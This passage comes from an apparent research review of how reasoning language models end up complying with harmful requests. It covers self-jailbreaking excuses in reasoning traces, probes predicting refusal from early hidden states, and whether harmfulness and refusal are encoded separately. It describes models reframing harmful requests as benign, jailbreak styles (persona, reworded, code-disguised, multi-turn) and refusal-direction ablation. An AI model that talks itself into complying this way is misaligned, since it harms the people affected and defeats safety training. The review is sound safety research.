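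A direction can also change its meaning within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on the hidden states of the chat model Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from false answers. They replayed a conversation in which the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness. The classifier's scores reversed for questions on that topic, with false answers scoring as more factual than true ones, but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. In some cases, steering along a direction had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

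A harmfulness direction taken from short classification answers could likewise mean something different twenty sentences into a trace. Steering after the excuse had the expected effect in s1.1-7B, so the direction's meaning is unlikely to have reversed completely, but a drop of 2.9 could still mean different things at different points in the trace.

### Unsafe answers without an excuse

The researchers selected all 102 instances because they contained a self-jailbreaking sentence. The instances can therefore be used to study what such sentences do, but not to estimate how many unsafe answers depend on them. Across the nine models, 20–60% of unsafe answers followed a trace with at least one such sentence. Yong and Bach acknowledge that the other 40–80% need another explanation.

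A model that makes an excuse for a harmful request in its reasoning also does not always comply. In a version of s1.1-7B retrained with as few as 50 safety examples, about 37% of the safe answers followed a trace that contained self-jailbreaking.

A fuller analysis would measure the projection after every kind of sentence, in traces that end in refusal as well as compliance. *HarmThoughts* (2026) provides part of the data for this. It labels each sentence in about 2,000 traces from four open models by its role in moving towards or away from harmful compliance.

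Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, give self-jailbreaking a much larger role. They divided traces into stages for identifying risk, analysing it and planning the response. On 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, nearly 80% of unsafe answers came after the model had identified the risk in the first stage. The share was 93.7% for the full-size DeepSeek-R1. They call all these cases self-jailbreaks and sort them into three types, with similar shares in each of five models.

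| Type | What happens in the trace | Share of self-jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The model decides that adding a warning makes it acceptable to answer | 57–59% |
| Benign reframing | The model reinterprets the user's intent as harmless | 37–41% |
| Logical fallacies | The model gets entangled in complex or contradictory conditions in the prompt | 2–5% |

Only benign reframing closely resembles what Yong and Bach describe. For DeepSeek-R1, it makes up 40.9% of the self-jailbreaks, or about 38% of all unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range of 20–60%. The match is loose because WildJailbreak requests are often disguised, so the user may have supplied the excuse.

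The warning type fits an action failure better, because a model that plans to attach a warning has not convinced itself that the request is harmless. But Mao and colleagues used another language model to classify the text of the traces, so their shares do not measure the harmfulness signal in the hidden states. If excuses suppress that signal, it should fall in traces that reframe the request as benign and fall less in those that only plan a warning.

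### Switching the thinking off

If a model uses its reasoning to justify complying with harmful requests, it should comply less often when it does not reason. *When Thinking Backfires* tested this with four Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, all four gave harmful answers more often with thinking on. The rate rose from 15.4% to 22.9% in the 4B model and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32B model. Yan and colleagues call this kind of increase "reasoning-induced misalignment", whether it comes from thinking before an answer or from training on reasoning tasks.

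The kind of reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on two versions of mathematics solutions, both edited by another model and similar in length. One version contained habits such as looking for confirmation of a first answer without re-examining it, and the other had these habits removed. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all eight models after training on the first version, but fell in five after training on the second. This supports the general idea that habits of justification weaken refusal, although the training data contained mathematics solutions, not excuses for harmful requests.

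The researchers also looked for attention heads that help the model refuse. With thinking off, the prompt contains an empty span where the trace would have been. Some heads in Qwen3-4B shifted their strongest attention from the token that marks the start of the model's turn to this empty span. Switching these heads off reduced the refusal signal more than switching off the same number of random heads. The researchers interpret this to mean that the heads support refusal by attending less to the trace, which limits rationalisation.

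The experiment gives only indirect support for that reading. Neither the empty span nor the start-of-turn token contains any reasoning. The researchers switched the heads off only with thinking disabled, so they showed that the heads support refusal when there is no trace. To show that ignoring an excuse helps the model refuse, they would need to block the heads' attention to the excuse in a real trace.

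Their probe results also pose a difficulty for Yong and Bach's account. In Qwen3-4B, harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable inside the trace, while the signals for refusal and compliance overlapped. This looks more like a failure to act on recognised harm. But the researchers averaged the scores over many trace tokens, which could hide a drop after particular sentences. A signal can also weaken considerably while the two groups remain separable.

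### Unsafe when asked, less harmful in the trace

A model can label a prompt unsafe when asked and still represent it as less harmful in the middle of a trace, because the two measurements are taken while it is doing different tasks. In the classification test, the model answers a question about safety at the end of the prompt. In the middle of the trace, it is predicting the next words of a plan for, say, a mock website. Its hidden state may then represent the task as the trace has reworded it, and a mock website is arguably less harmful than a real one. Information about the original request could still be available at the prompt's tokens, where attention heads could retrieve it if a question required it.

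Work by Lampinen and colleagues suggests a related explanation. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores for factual answers rose and fell depending on which side was speaking. The researchers take this to mean that the hidden states follow the role the model is playing, without a lasting change in its knowledge. A trace that describes a hypothetical student's research project may have a similar effect.

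But the role can also change the model's answers. After the conversation about consciousness, Gemma's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about that topic, but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions. So a reasoning model that has just excused a request might no longer label it unsafe.

Yong and Bach asked for the label straight after the prompt. Asking again right after a self-jailbreaking sentence, with the original request repeated word for word, would help distinguish the explanations. If the model still answered "unsafe", the drop would mostly reflect the sentence or the reworded task, and the harmful response would look like an action failure. If the model answered "safe", that would be much stronger evidence that it had argued itself out of recognising the harm.

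## The view that the outcome is largely settled before the reasoning starts

Ri and colleagues argue that the outcome is usually settled before the model writes any excuse in its reasoning trace. In their account, the hidden states already favour refusal or compliance when thinking begins, and the trace mostly continues in that direction. If so, most unsafe answers result from how the model processes the prompt, and both the excuses and any later fading of the harmfulness signal come too late to explain them.

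### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which look harmful at first glance. Most of the harmful prompts were disguised requests from WildJailbreak, because the better-aligned models refuse nearly everything in some of the standard sets. Each model generated one trace and answer per prompt. An answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled it as one.

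The researchers then trained a logistic-regression probe on the final-layer hidden state of the first thinking token. On held-out prompts, it predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76–88%. When they pooled harmful and harmless prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.90 for Phi-4-Reasoning to 0.97 for Qwen3-8B.

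A second probe, given only the identity of the first token, scored between 0.50 and 0.60, so the models do not simply open with one word before refusing and another before complying. But the hidden state at that token also carries information about the whole prompt. Some topics may nearly always lead to refusal, and the words of the request might be enough to predict it. A text classifier trained on the prompts would therefore be a stricter control.

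Probes at 20 evenly spaced positions in the prompt predicted the outcome poorly until near the end, where they did much better. A token's hidden state can depend only on the text up to that point, so the model has processed the complete request only at the last few positions. The late improvement shows when the necessary information becomes available, but it is weaker evidence that the model makes a decision at that point.

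### The refusal valley

To follow the signal through the trace, Ri and colleagues measured how far apart the two outcomes lie at each of their 100 rescaled positions. They used a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio,

$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert\mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W(t)},$$

where $\mu_R(t)$ and $\mu_C(t)$ are the average hidden states at position *t* for traces that end in refusal and in compliance. The numerator is the squared distance between these averages. The denominator adds up the variance of every coordinate within the two groups.

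Suppose the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the squared distance between them is 4. If the variances add up to 8, *J* is 0.5. If they add up to 32, *J* falls to 0.125, even though the averages are the same distance apart.

In all four models, *J*(*t*) is high at the first token, drops through the middle of the trace and rises again at the end. This U-shape, called the refusal valley, also appears in five more models, including the larger Qwen3-32B and the distilled 8B model.

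The model may keep its early leaning through the valley in *J*(*t*). In the middle of thinking, hidden states vary with the topic of each sentence, which increases the denominator relative to the gap between the groups. By the end, many traces have stated a conclusion, so the text helps to separate the groups. The groups also differ in outcome rather than in the harmfulness of the request, so a low *J*(*t*) is not direct evidence that the harmfulness signal has faded.

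### How much later thinking changes

Ri and colleagues next tested whether the outcome can still vary once the model has begun to think. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight answers from each shortened trace. If $q_{m,B}$ is the share of refusals among the answers from trace *m* cut at *B*, then

$$\text{Continuation variance}(B)=\mathbb{E}_m\big[4\,q_{m,B}(1-q_{m,B})\big].$$

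Each term is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. If every answer were a coin flip, the expected value would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight flips usually don't split evenly.

Continuation variance was already below 0.2 in every model with 20% of the trace fixed, and it fell further as more was fixed. For comparison, a refusal rate of 95% gives a variance of 0.19.

Comparing this with a coin flip makes the result look stronger than it is. Many prompts get the same response whatever the trace, so the variance in their responses is close to zero before thinking starts. The variance when no trace is fixed would be a better baseline.

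The measure also treats each cut separately. In their tests of shorter thinking, the researchers cut the trace and made the model answer immediately. If they did the same here, all eight answers could be refusals at the 20% cut and compliant at the 80% cut, with zero variance at both. Longer thinking did raise compliance in most models.

Comparing outcomes with thinking on and off is a more direct test. The researchers sampled 32 answers per prompt with thinking and 32 without, and took the more common outcome in each case. The two outcomes matched for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Forcing models to think past the point where they would normally stop also changed little. For most prompts, then, the model does not need the trace to reach its usual outcome, though the exceptions, up to 30% of prompts, are too many to ignore.

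### Changes of stance within the trace

Many traces read like deliberation. A model may raise a legal concern, dismiss it and then return to it. To test whether these changes of stance affect the answer, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful. Three language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Whenever the stance switched between refusal and compliance, the researchers made two shortened versions of the trace, one ending before the passage that made the switch and one ending after it, and sampled 100 answers from each.

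Only 15–34% of traces contained a switch, and 71–92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. With 100 answers per version, the test would usually miss a shift from 50% to 60%, so some of the remaining switches may have had a modest, undetected effect.

When a switch had a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers towards the new stance. Such switches were rare, averaging between 0.09 and 0.19 per trace. GPT-OSS-20B changed its stance least often, but about 28% of its switches affected the answer, compared with 8% in Qwen3-8B.

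These results limit how many unsafe answers self-jailbreaking can explain. An excuse the model writes after the outcome is fixed is a rationalisation, even if it lowers the harmfulness signal. An excuse written earlier can still decide the outcome.

### Different traces for the same prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute a larger role to the trace. They collected 1,946 prompts from five benchmarks and added 500 borderline ones for this test, because models such as GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the original prompts. They generated five traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace. A language model scored every answer from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for specific and convincing compliance.

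If the trace affects the outcome, answers that share a trace should vary less than answers drawn from all five traces. Suppose one trace always leads to a score of 0 and another always leads to 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across both traces together but zero within each. The averages over all prompts were:

| Model | Standard deviation across traces | Standard deviation within a trace |
|---|---|---|
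| Distilled 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Distilled 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop would appear even if the trace had no influence, because five scores tend to have a smaller standard deviation than twenty-five. If a model complies half the time and every score is 0 or 1, this effect lowers the average standard deviation by about 12%. If it complies only 4% of the time, the reduction is about 50%, as large as the drop in the distilled models. The table may therefore overstate the influence of the trace.

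Individual prompts give firmer evidence. For some, the standard deviation of the outcome was close to 0.5 across traces but close to zero within each trace. When the distilled 8B model was asked for help with identity theft, for example, two of its five traces always led to full compliance and the other three always led to refusal. If the trace had no influence, this pattern would almost never occur by chance. The outcome for such prompts cannot have been fixed before the reasoning began.

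A consistent outcome also does not prove that the model settled it before reasoning. A model that solves a sum correctly every time may still need to work through the steps. Likewise, an outcome that the first-token probe can predict may still depend on the reasoning that follows.

### The power of the opening sentence

To find where in the trace the outcome forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts whose outcome varied a lot between traces but very little within a single trace. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. From each of these starting points, they had the model regenerate the rest of the trace and the answer ten times.

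In the distilled 8B model, the outcomes usually stopped varying after the first few sentences, and often after the first. For the identity-theft request, the model refused in all 15 attempts when its reasoning began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". When it began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score was 0.98. In the published examples, the model tends to refuse after openings that describe a user's request and to comply after openings that take on the task as its own, though there are exceptions. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in the distilled 7B model, which learned from the same teacher.

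The model samples its opening sentence at random. If that sentence determines the outcome, the outcome is settled soon after the reasoning starts rather than before it. This agrees with the finding in *First Token Matters* that forcing a single opening word prevented most of the 8B model's harmful answers.

GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes became fixed more gradually along the trace. Its training on safety policies may be the reason, but the two models also differ in size, and their outcomes were uncertain on different prompts. The examples for GPT-OSS-20B include a request for a post against surrogacy, which is much less clearly harmful than identity theft. A borderline request may take longer to judge.

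Yamaguchi et al. and Yang et al. both found that a single direction controls refusal less well in reasoning models than in chat models, as we would expect if the outcome also depends on the text of the trace.

### Why both results can be true

A probe can predict outcomes very well overall even when some are still undecided. Suppose a model always refuses 40 prompts and always answers another 40, while a coin flip during the trace settles the remaining 20. A probe whose only information is each prompt's refusal probability gives the three groups scores of 1, 0 and 0.5.

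On average, 50 prompts end in refusal and 50 in compliance, which makes 2,500 pairs of one refused and one answered prompt. The probe scores the 40 prompts that the model always refuses above all 50 answered ones, so it ranks 2,000 pairs correctly. It also scores the 10 coin-flip prompts that end in refusal above the 40 prompts that the model always answers, which adds 400 correct pairs. The 10 coin-flip prompts that end in refusal tie with the 10 that end in compliance, and these 100 ties count as 50 correct pairs. The AUROC is therefore 2,450/2,500, or 0.98, and the balanced accuracy is 90%, even though the probe does no better than chance at predicting the outcome for a fifth of the prompts.

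More generally, if the outcome is a coin flip for a share *c* of prompts and the rest split evenly between certain refusal and certain compliance, the best possible AUROC is $1-c^2/2$. An AUROC of 0.95 is then compatible with coin flips on 32% of prompts, and 0.84 with 57%. These shares are upper limits, because a real probe also makes errors on prompts whose outcome is certain.

The example also comes close to a measurement by Yamaguchi and colleagues. If 20 of the 100 prompts are coin flips, the average standard deviation across traces is 0.10, and they measured 0.105 for Qwen3-8B. Fixing the trace would reduce this to zero in the example, but in Qwen3-8B it fell only to 0.065, so a good deal of the variation arose in the answer itself, which may have been more detailed on some attempts than on others.

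The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most outcomes follow from the prompt, and the rest depend on which trace the model happens to generate. In the distilled models, even these remaining outcomes are often fixed within a few sentences, well before the 20% point of a long trace. The share that depends on the trace varies with the prompts, and both studies deliberately included difficult or borderline ones.

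### How prediction improves along the trace

A probe's accuracy can also show whether the trace adds information. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested this in several models, including s1.1-7B, the main model in the self-jailbreaking study. They trained a probe on hidden states at the ends of sentences to predict whether the answer would be safe. They report F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, which combine the share of answers predicted to be safe that were safe with the share of safe answers that the probe found.

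For s1.1-7B, the score rose steadily from about 50 before the trace began to 75–80 at the end, whether the model had 500 or 4,000 tokens for thinking. Random guessing at the correct overall rate scored 27 on the 500-token data, so the early hidden states were informative, but Chan and colleagues concluded that a reliable prediction requires about half the trace.

This seems to allow the trace more influence on the outcome than the first-token result does. However, the scores are not directly comparable, because Chan and colleagues used only harmful prompts and a model that had no safety training after it learned to reason. The steady rise could mean that the outcome becomes more settled as the model reasons, or that an outcome settled from the start becomes easier to detect.

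The hidden states predicted the outcome better than the wording of the trace did. Given complete 500-token traces, a probe on the hidden states scored 69.1, while GPT-4.1-nano scored 52.1 from the text. This fits the finding that most stance changes have no effect on the answer.

A similar pattern appears when models decide whether to use an external tool, such as a function that searches for a hairdresser. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B with two benchmarks. Before the first reasoning token, the probes predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The probes became less accurate 5–10% of the way into the trace and recovered by the end. The valley may therefore be a general feature of reasoning traces rather than specific to safety.

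Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models with a direction computed just before thinking began. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while an unrelated direction reversed none. Many of the altered traces contained invented justifications. For example, a steered model that was asked to play a song, but had only a volume control available, reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

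But the researchers kept steering throughout generation, so the result does not show that the choice was final before the first token. Steering Qwen3-4B towards tool use on one benchmark reversed 62% of decisions with thinking on and only 29% with thinking off. The trace seems to have amplified the effect of steering, which would be unlikely if it only recorded a decision the model had already made.

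### Early recognition of harm and an early decision to comply

The hidden states at the start of thinking could indicate that the request is harmful, that the model will comply, or both. If they indicate both, the unsafe answer looks like an action failure from the start.

A prompt's harmfulness can be detected from hidden states before the model starts reasoning. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, projected the last prompt token's hidden state onto a separate harm direction at each layer, then classified prompts by how the projection changed across layers. Their classifier reached an average F1 of 83.4 on Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, compared with 84.7 without thinking. It predicts whether the prompt is harmful, not whether the model will comply, and they did not test hidden states during the trace.

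On WildJailbreak alone, the score in thinking mode was 90.4. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with 85.7% of harmful prompts from the same collection. That is more than twice the rate in *First Token Matters*, which counted only answers that a classifier judged unsafe. By either measure, the model often complies with prompts from a collection in which harm is usually detectable before it starts to think. This does not establish that the model uses that information. The classifier that scored 90.4 was also trained on data that shares a source with WildJailbreak, which may have raised its score.

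The first-token probe also detects more than harm. A probe that detected only whether each prompt was harmful would predict refusal with an AUROC of roughly 0.55–0.65, calculated from the compliance and over-refusal rates that Ri and colleagues report. It would score this low because the models comply with many harmful prompts and, in some cases, refuse many harmless ones. The actual probe scored 0.90–0.97 on the pooled prompts, so it must also detect something else, such as a leaning towards compliance or refusal, or a finer distinction between blatant and disguised requests.

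A small study of a model without a reasoning trace suggests that the model recognises harm before it decides how to respond. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, translated the hidden states of Gemma-3-27B into ordinary language as it handled unsafe medical requests. In 11 of 14 requests that it refused, the translations contained a safety concern while the model was still reading, but a refusal appeared only once it began to answer. The translations come from another trained model, which may add its own knowledge.

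*First Token Matters* reports an early drop in refusal that also supports this view, because the drop comes after the model has read the prompt. At that point, the gap between the distilled models and their chat counterparts, measured relative to the average size of the projections, widened by 189% in the 8B model, 100% in the 14B and 20% in the 7B. But the 7B model gave harmful answers more often than the 8B model, so the size of the drop alone does not explain how often a model complies.

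## Do the probes detect harmfulness or the intention to refuse?

Under both accounts, a model that complies with a harmful request should have a weak refusal signal by the time it answers. The accounts differ over whether the harmfulness signal stays high (an action failure) or also falls (a recognition failure). A study that mistakes one signal for the other can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if its measurements are sound.

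Harmfulness and the intention to refuse are easy to confuse because a well-behaved model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. To separate them, researchers need harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

### Two tokens at the end of the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such mistakes in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a study of chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. The model has read the full request by both points. They chose these positions because the models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the closing markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

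The researchers sorted plain instructions, with no jailbreak wording, into four groups by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. The two groups the model handled correctly, refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones, served as reference clusters. For accepted harmful instructions and refused harmless ones, the researchers measured which cluster was closer in each layer.

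| Mistake | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Hidden states therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by behaviour at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, and only at the last instruction token did both kinds of mistake group by harmfulness in every model. Probing for the harmfulness signal at another token, such as one in the middle of a trace, may miss it.

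Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the right-hand column. States at the last prompt token might still group by harmfulness if the model had misjudged the instructions it mishandled. If it mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, it would answer the request, and the state would sit with those of harmless requests. Clusters alone can't rule this out, so the researchers used steering.

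### The reply-inversion test

The harmfulness direction comes from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. But steering a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone do not show what each direction represents.

Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it require opposite replies. After the request, they asked the model "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

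The model answered "No" when asked about a request to make a cake. Steering it along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The model answered "Certainly" when asked about a request to make a bomb. Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this answer to "No".

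The harmfulness direction turns a helpful reply into a refusal without the added question, and changes "No" to "Certainly" with it. This result is convincing because a direction that merely promoted negative words could not do both.

The refusal direction is harder to interpret. In the cake example the answer was already "No", so a direction that promotes negative words would leave it unchanged even if the model's judgment changed. In the bomb example the direction produced "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction promotes words that express refusal. This fits both examples better than the idea that the direction lowers judged harm, because lowering judged harm should not make a model refuse harmless requests.

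A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post objected that answering "No" is not refusing, because refusing would mean declining to answer the question. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. A refusal probe may therefore detect only that words such as "sorry" or "no" are likely to come next, rather than an intention to refuse.

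The two signals also diverge when safety training fails. In some kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training), the refusal signal dropped while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Further training that taught models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on their harmfulness signal. A classifier built on this signal detected 75% of the persuasion-based prompts that had got past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. By the definitions used here, the detected prompts led to action failures, at least judging by the signal at the end of the prompt. The quarter that the classifier missed may include recognition failures.

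### The two signals while the model answers

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended both directions to tokens that the model generates, mainly in the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. HARC is a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together, and the measurements were the groundwork for it. The researchers averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of response: refusals of harmful requests, harmful answers to harmful requests, and ordinary answers to harmless requests. To obtain the harmful answers, they ablated the refusal direction so that the model complied. The two directions are

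$$v_{\text{harm}}=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{benign}},\qquad v_{\text{ref}}=\bar h_{\text{refusal}}-\bar h_{\text{harmful}},$$

each then scaled to length one.

Both terms in the refusal direction come from harmful requests, so the topic of the request largely cancels out. The harmfulness direction compares two kinds of compliance, so it should not simply detect refusal. The average for harmful answers appears in both formulas with opposite signs, so three unrelated averages would give a cosine of about −0.5. Chua and colleagues instead found cosines near 0 in the late layers, meaning the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

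The separation between harmfulness and refusal depends strongly on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt and the response all lie close together at layer 12. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions still align, as do the two refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions are nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. Researchers who picked different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether there is one signal or two.

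Chua and colleagues then examined three kinds of successful jailbreak. In the prompt, persona-based requests had a strong harmfulness signal but a weak refusal signal. Reworded requests had a strong refusal signal, but their harmfulness signal was below the usual level for harmless requests. For requests disguised as computer code, both signals were weak. While the model was answering persona-based and reworded requests, both signals were strong, as they are for ordinary harmful requests. The model therefore seems to have missed the harm in the reworded prompts and detected it in its own answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that recognition returns too late to change the response.

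This is good evidence that a model can produce harmful text while its hidden states represent the text as harmful. It is weaker evidence that recognition persists throughout the answer, because the measurement for each kind of jailbreak comes from the token where its signal peaked. The harmfulness direction may also partly detect the dangerous vocabulary that appears in dangerous instructions.

The refusal signal recovered while the model was complying, which counts against treating a high refusal score as an intention to refuse. Chua and colleagues explain the recovery as a refusal response that comes too late. It could also mean that their refusal direction still contains some harmfulness. Either way, a strong refusal signal partway through a response does not guarantee that the model would refuse if nothing interfered.

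The model more plausibly failed to recognise harm in the code-disguised requests. Both signals remained weaker during the answer, and Chua and colleagues treat these requests as a case in which the model has little harmfulness signal to use.

### Harm spread over several messages

When an attacker spreads a harmful request over a conversation, text also accumulates before the unsafe answer. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied such conversations in three chat models, using three automated attack methods. They computed harmfulness directions at the last token of the attacker's message and a refusal-related direction at the end-of-turn marker.

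Harmful and harmless conversations generally became easier to tell apart in later turns. If the attacks had worked by hiding the harm, the harmfulness signal should have stayed weak or faded as the conversation went on. The harmfulness directions separated their groups better than the refusal-related direction in most settings, and the cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was low. Separation was best when the model had the whole conversation and usually fell when the researchers removed the earlier messages, so the harmfulness signal seems to draw on earlier turns.

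The comparison between harmfulness and refusal is less reliable. The refusal-related direction contrasts successful attacks with failed ones, but an attack can fail without a refusal. Both groups are also harmful, so they are probably harder to separate than harmful and harmless conversations. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the rise over time may occur because later messages state the harmful aim more openly. In a reasoning trace, the model may instead add excuses that make the request sound less harmful.

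### Harm before refusal in other architectures

Two studies of less common architectures also find separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. After one pass, a probe could already separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as at full depth, where it scored 0.98–0.99. The refusal direction still differed from its full-depth version. The cosine similarity between the two was at most 0.84, in the model that also lost the least refusal when it ran with fewer passes.

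In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10 between the harm direction and the change in hidden states that accompanies refusal. The harmfulness signal peaked in the middle layers, while the refusal-related change kept growing into the late layers. But the harmfulness signal was weak. At its peak, the gap between harmful and harmless requests was 0.95 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The signal may therefore be distinct from refusal but still a poor guide to whether a particular request is harmful.

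### Evidence against a clean separation

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide. The study gave eight open models the same harmful requests either as conversation or with access to tools, such as functions that query a database or change a file. The harmfulness direction contrasts harmful with harmless requests, while the refusal direction contrasts refusal with compliance among harmful requests only. Their similarity was 0.76–0.97 of the attainable maximum. This maximum is a fairer standard than a cosine of 1, because two directions estimated from limited data would rarely reach 1 even if they were the same.

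Rodríguez and colleagues may disagree with Zhao and colleagues partly because of where each study measured. Rodríguez and colleagues took both directions from the token just before the response, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states group by whether the model refuses or complies. In conversation, the eight models refused between 73% and nearly 100% of the harmful requests, so comparing harmful with harmless requests at that token is almost the same as comparing refusal with compliance, and the two directions should look alike.

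The models still did not always refuse when their hidden states indicated harm. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the harmful requests in conversation but only 10% when instructed to carry them out with tools. Across the models, harm remained easy to detect in both settings, but the hidden states had to indicate considerably more harm before a model refused a tool request than in conversation, which Rodríguez and colleagues describe as a higher threshold for refusal.

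If a model refuses only when a signal in its hidden states exceeds a threshold, it is harder to tell whether compliance reflects a failure to recognise harm or a failure to act on it. When harm and refusal lie along nearly the same direction, the signal could have weakened below a fixed threshold, or the threshold could have risen above an unchanged signal. A refusal direction that mainly reflects the strength of perceived harm would show the first change but could miss the second.

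Refusal may also involve several signals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6 with each other, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced.

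Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in categories such as vague or unsupported ones. The directions may differ partly because of subject matter, since each category has its own prompts. Even so, a probe trained on phrases like "I'm sorry" could give a low score to a model that is about to deflect the request or ask for clarification.

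Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, reported that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. The two findings are compatible if refusals on safety grounds resemble one another but differ from other refusals. Joad and colleagues did find that the safety categories clustered together.

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* reports that, in Qwen3-1.7B, the sets of directions related to harm, refusal and instructions contained both overlapping and separate information. Partial overlap is probably a better general description than complete separation or a single shared signal. The amount of overlap depends on the token, the layer and the examples that define each direction.

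### What the three probes learned

Most of these results come from chat models or models with their reasoning switched off. Yamaguchi and colleagues found refusal less cleanly localised in reasoning models, so the exact positions and angles may not hold in a reasoning trace. The training contrast still matters there, because a probe learns to separate the classes it is trained on.

| Study | Groups that define the probe or direction | What a high score may indicate |
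|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones | Harmfulness, coming refusal or both |
| Ri and colleagues | Refused and answered requests, with harmful and harmless ones in both groups | Coming refusal, or features of requests that tend to lead to it |
| Yong and Bach | The same questions, labelled harmful or harmless on instruction | Judged harm, or the model being about to write "unsafe" |

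### The confound in the cliff probe

The training contrast of Yin and colleagues does not separate harmfulness from upcoming refusal, as a small example shows. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for each. Refused harmful requests average (3, 1) and answered harmless ones average (0, 0). A probe along the difference between these averages, (3, 1), scores a state by adding three times its first coordinate to its second. The two averages score 10 and 0, and the midpoint is 5.

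A harmful request that the model is about to fulfil, at (3, 0), scores 9 and counts as a refusal. A harmless request that it is about to refuse, at (0, 1), scores 1 and counts as a normal answer. The probe is wrong about the behaviour both times, yet it would classify the two training groups perfectly. If the averages were (1, 3) and (0, 0) instead, the probe would respond mainly to refusal. The same two requests would then lie at (1, 0) and (0, 3) and score 1 and 9, so the probe would predict both behaviours correctly. Researchers cannot tell these two kinds of probe apart from high accuracy on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Testing on JailbreakBench does not help either if the model refuses the harmful requests there too.

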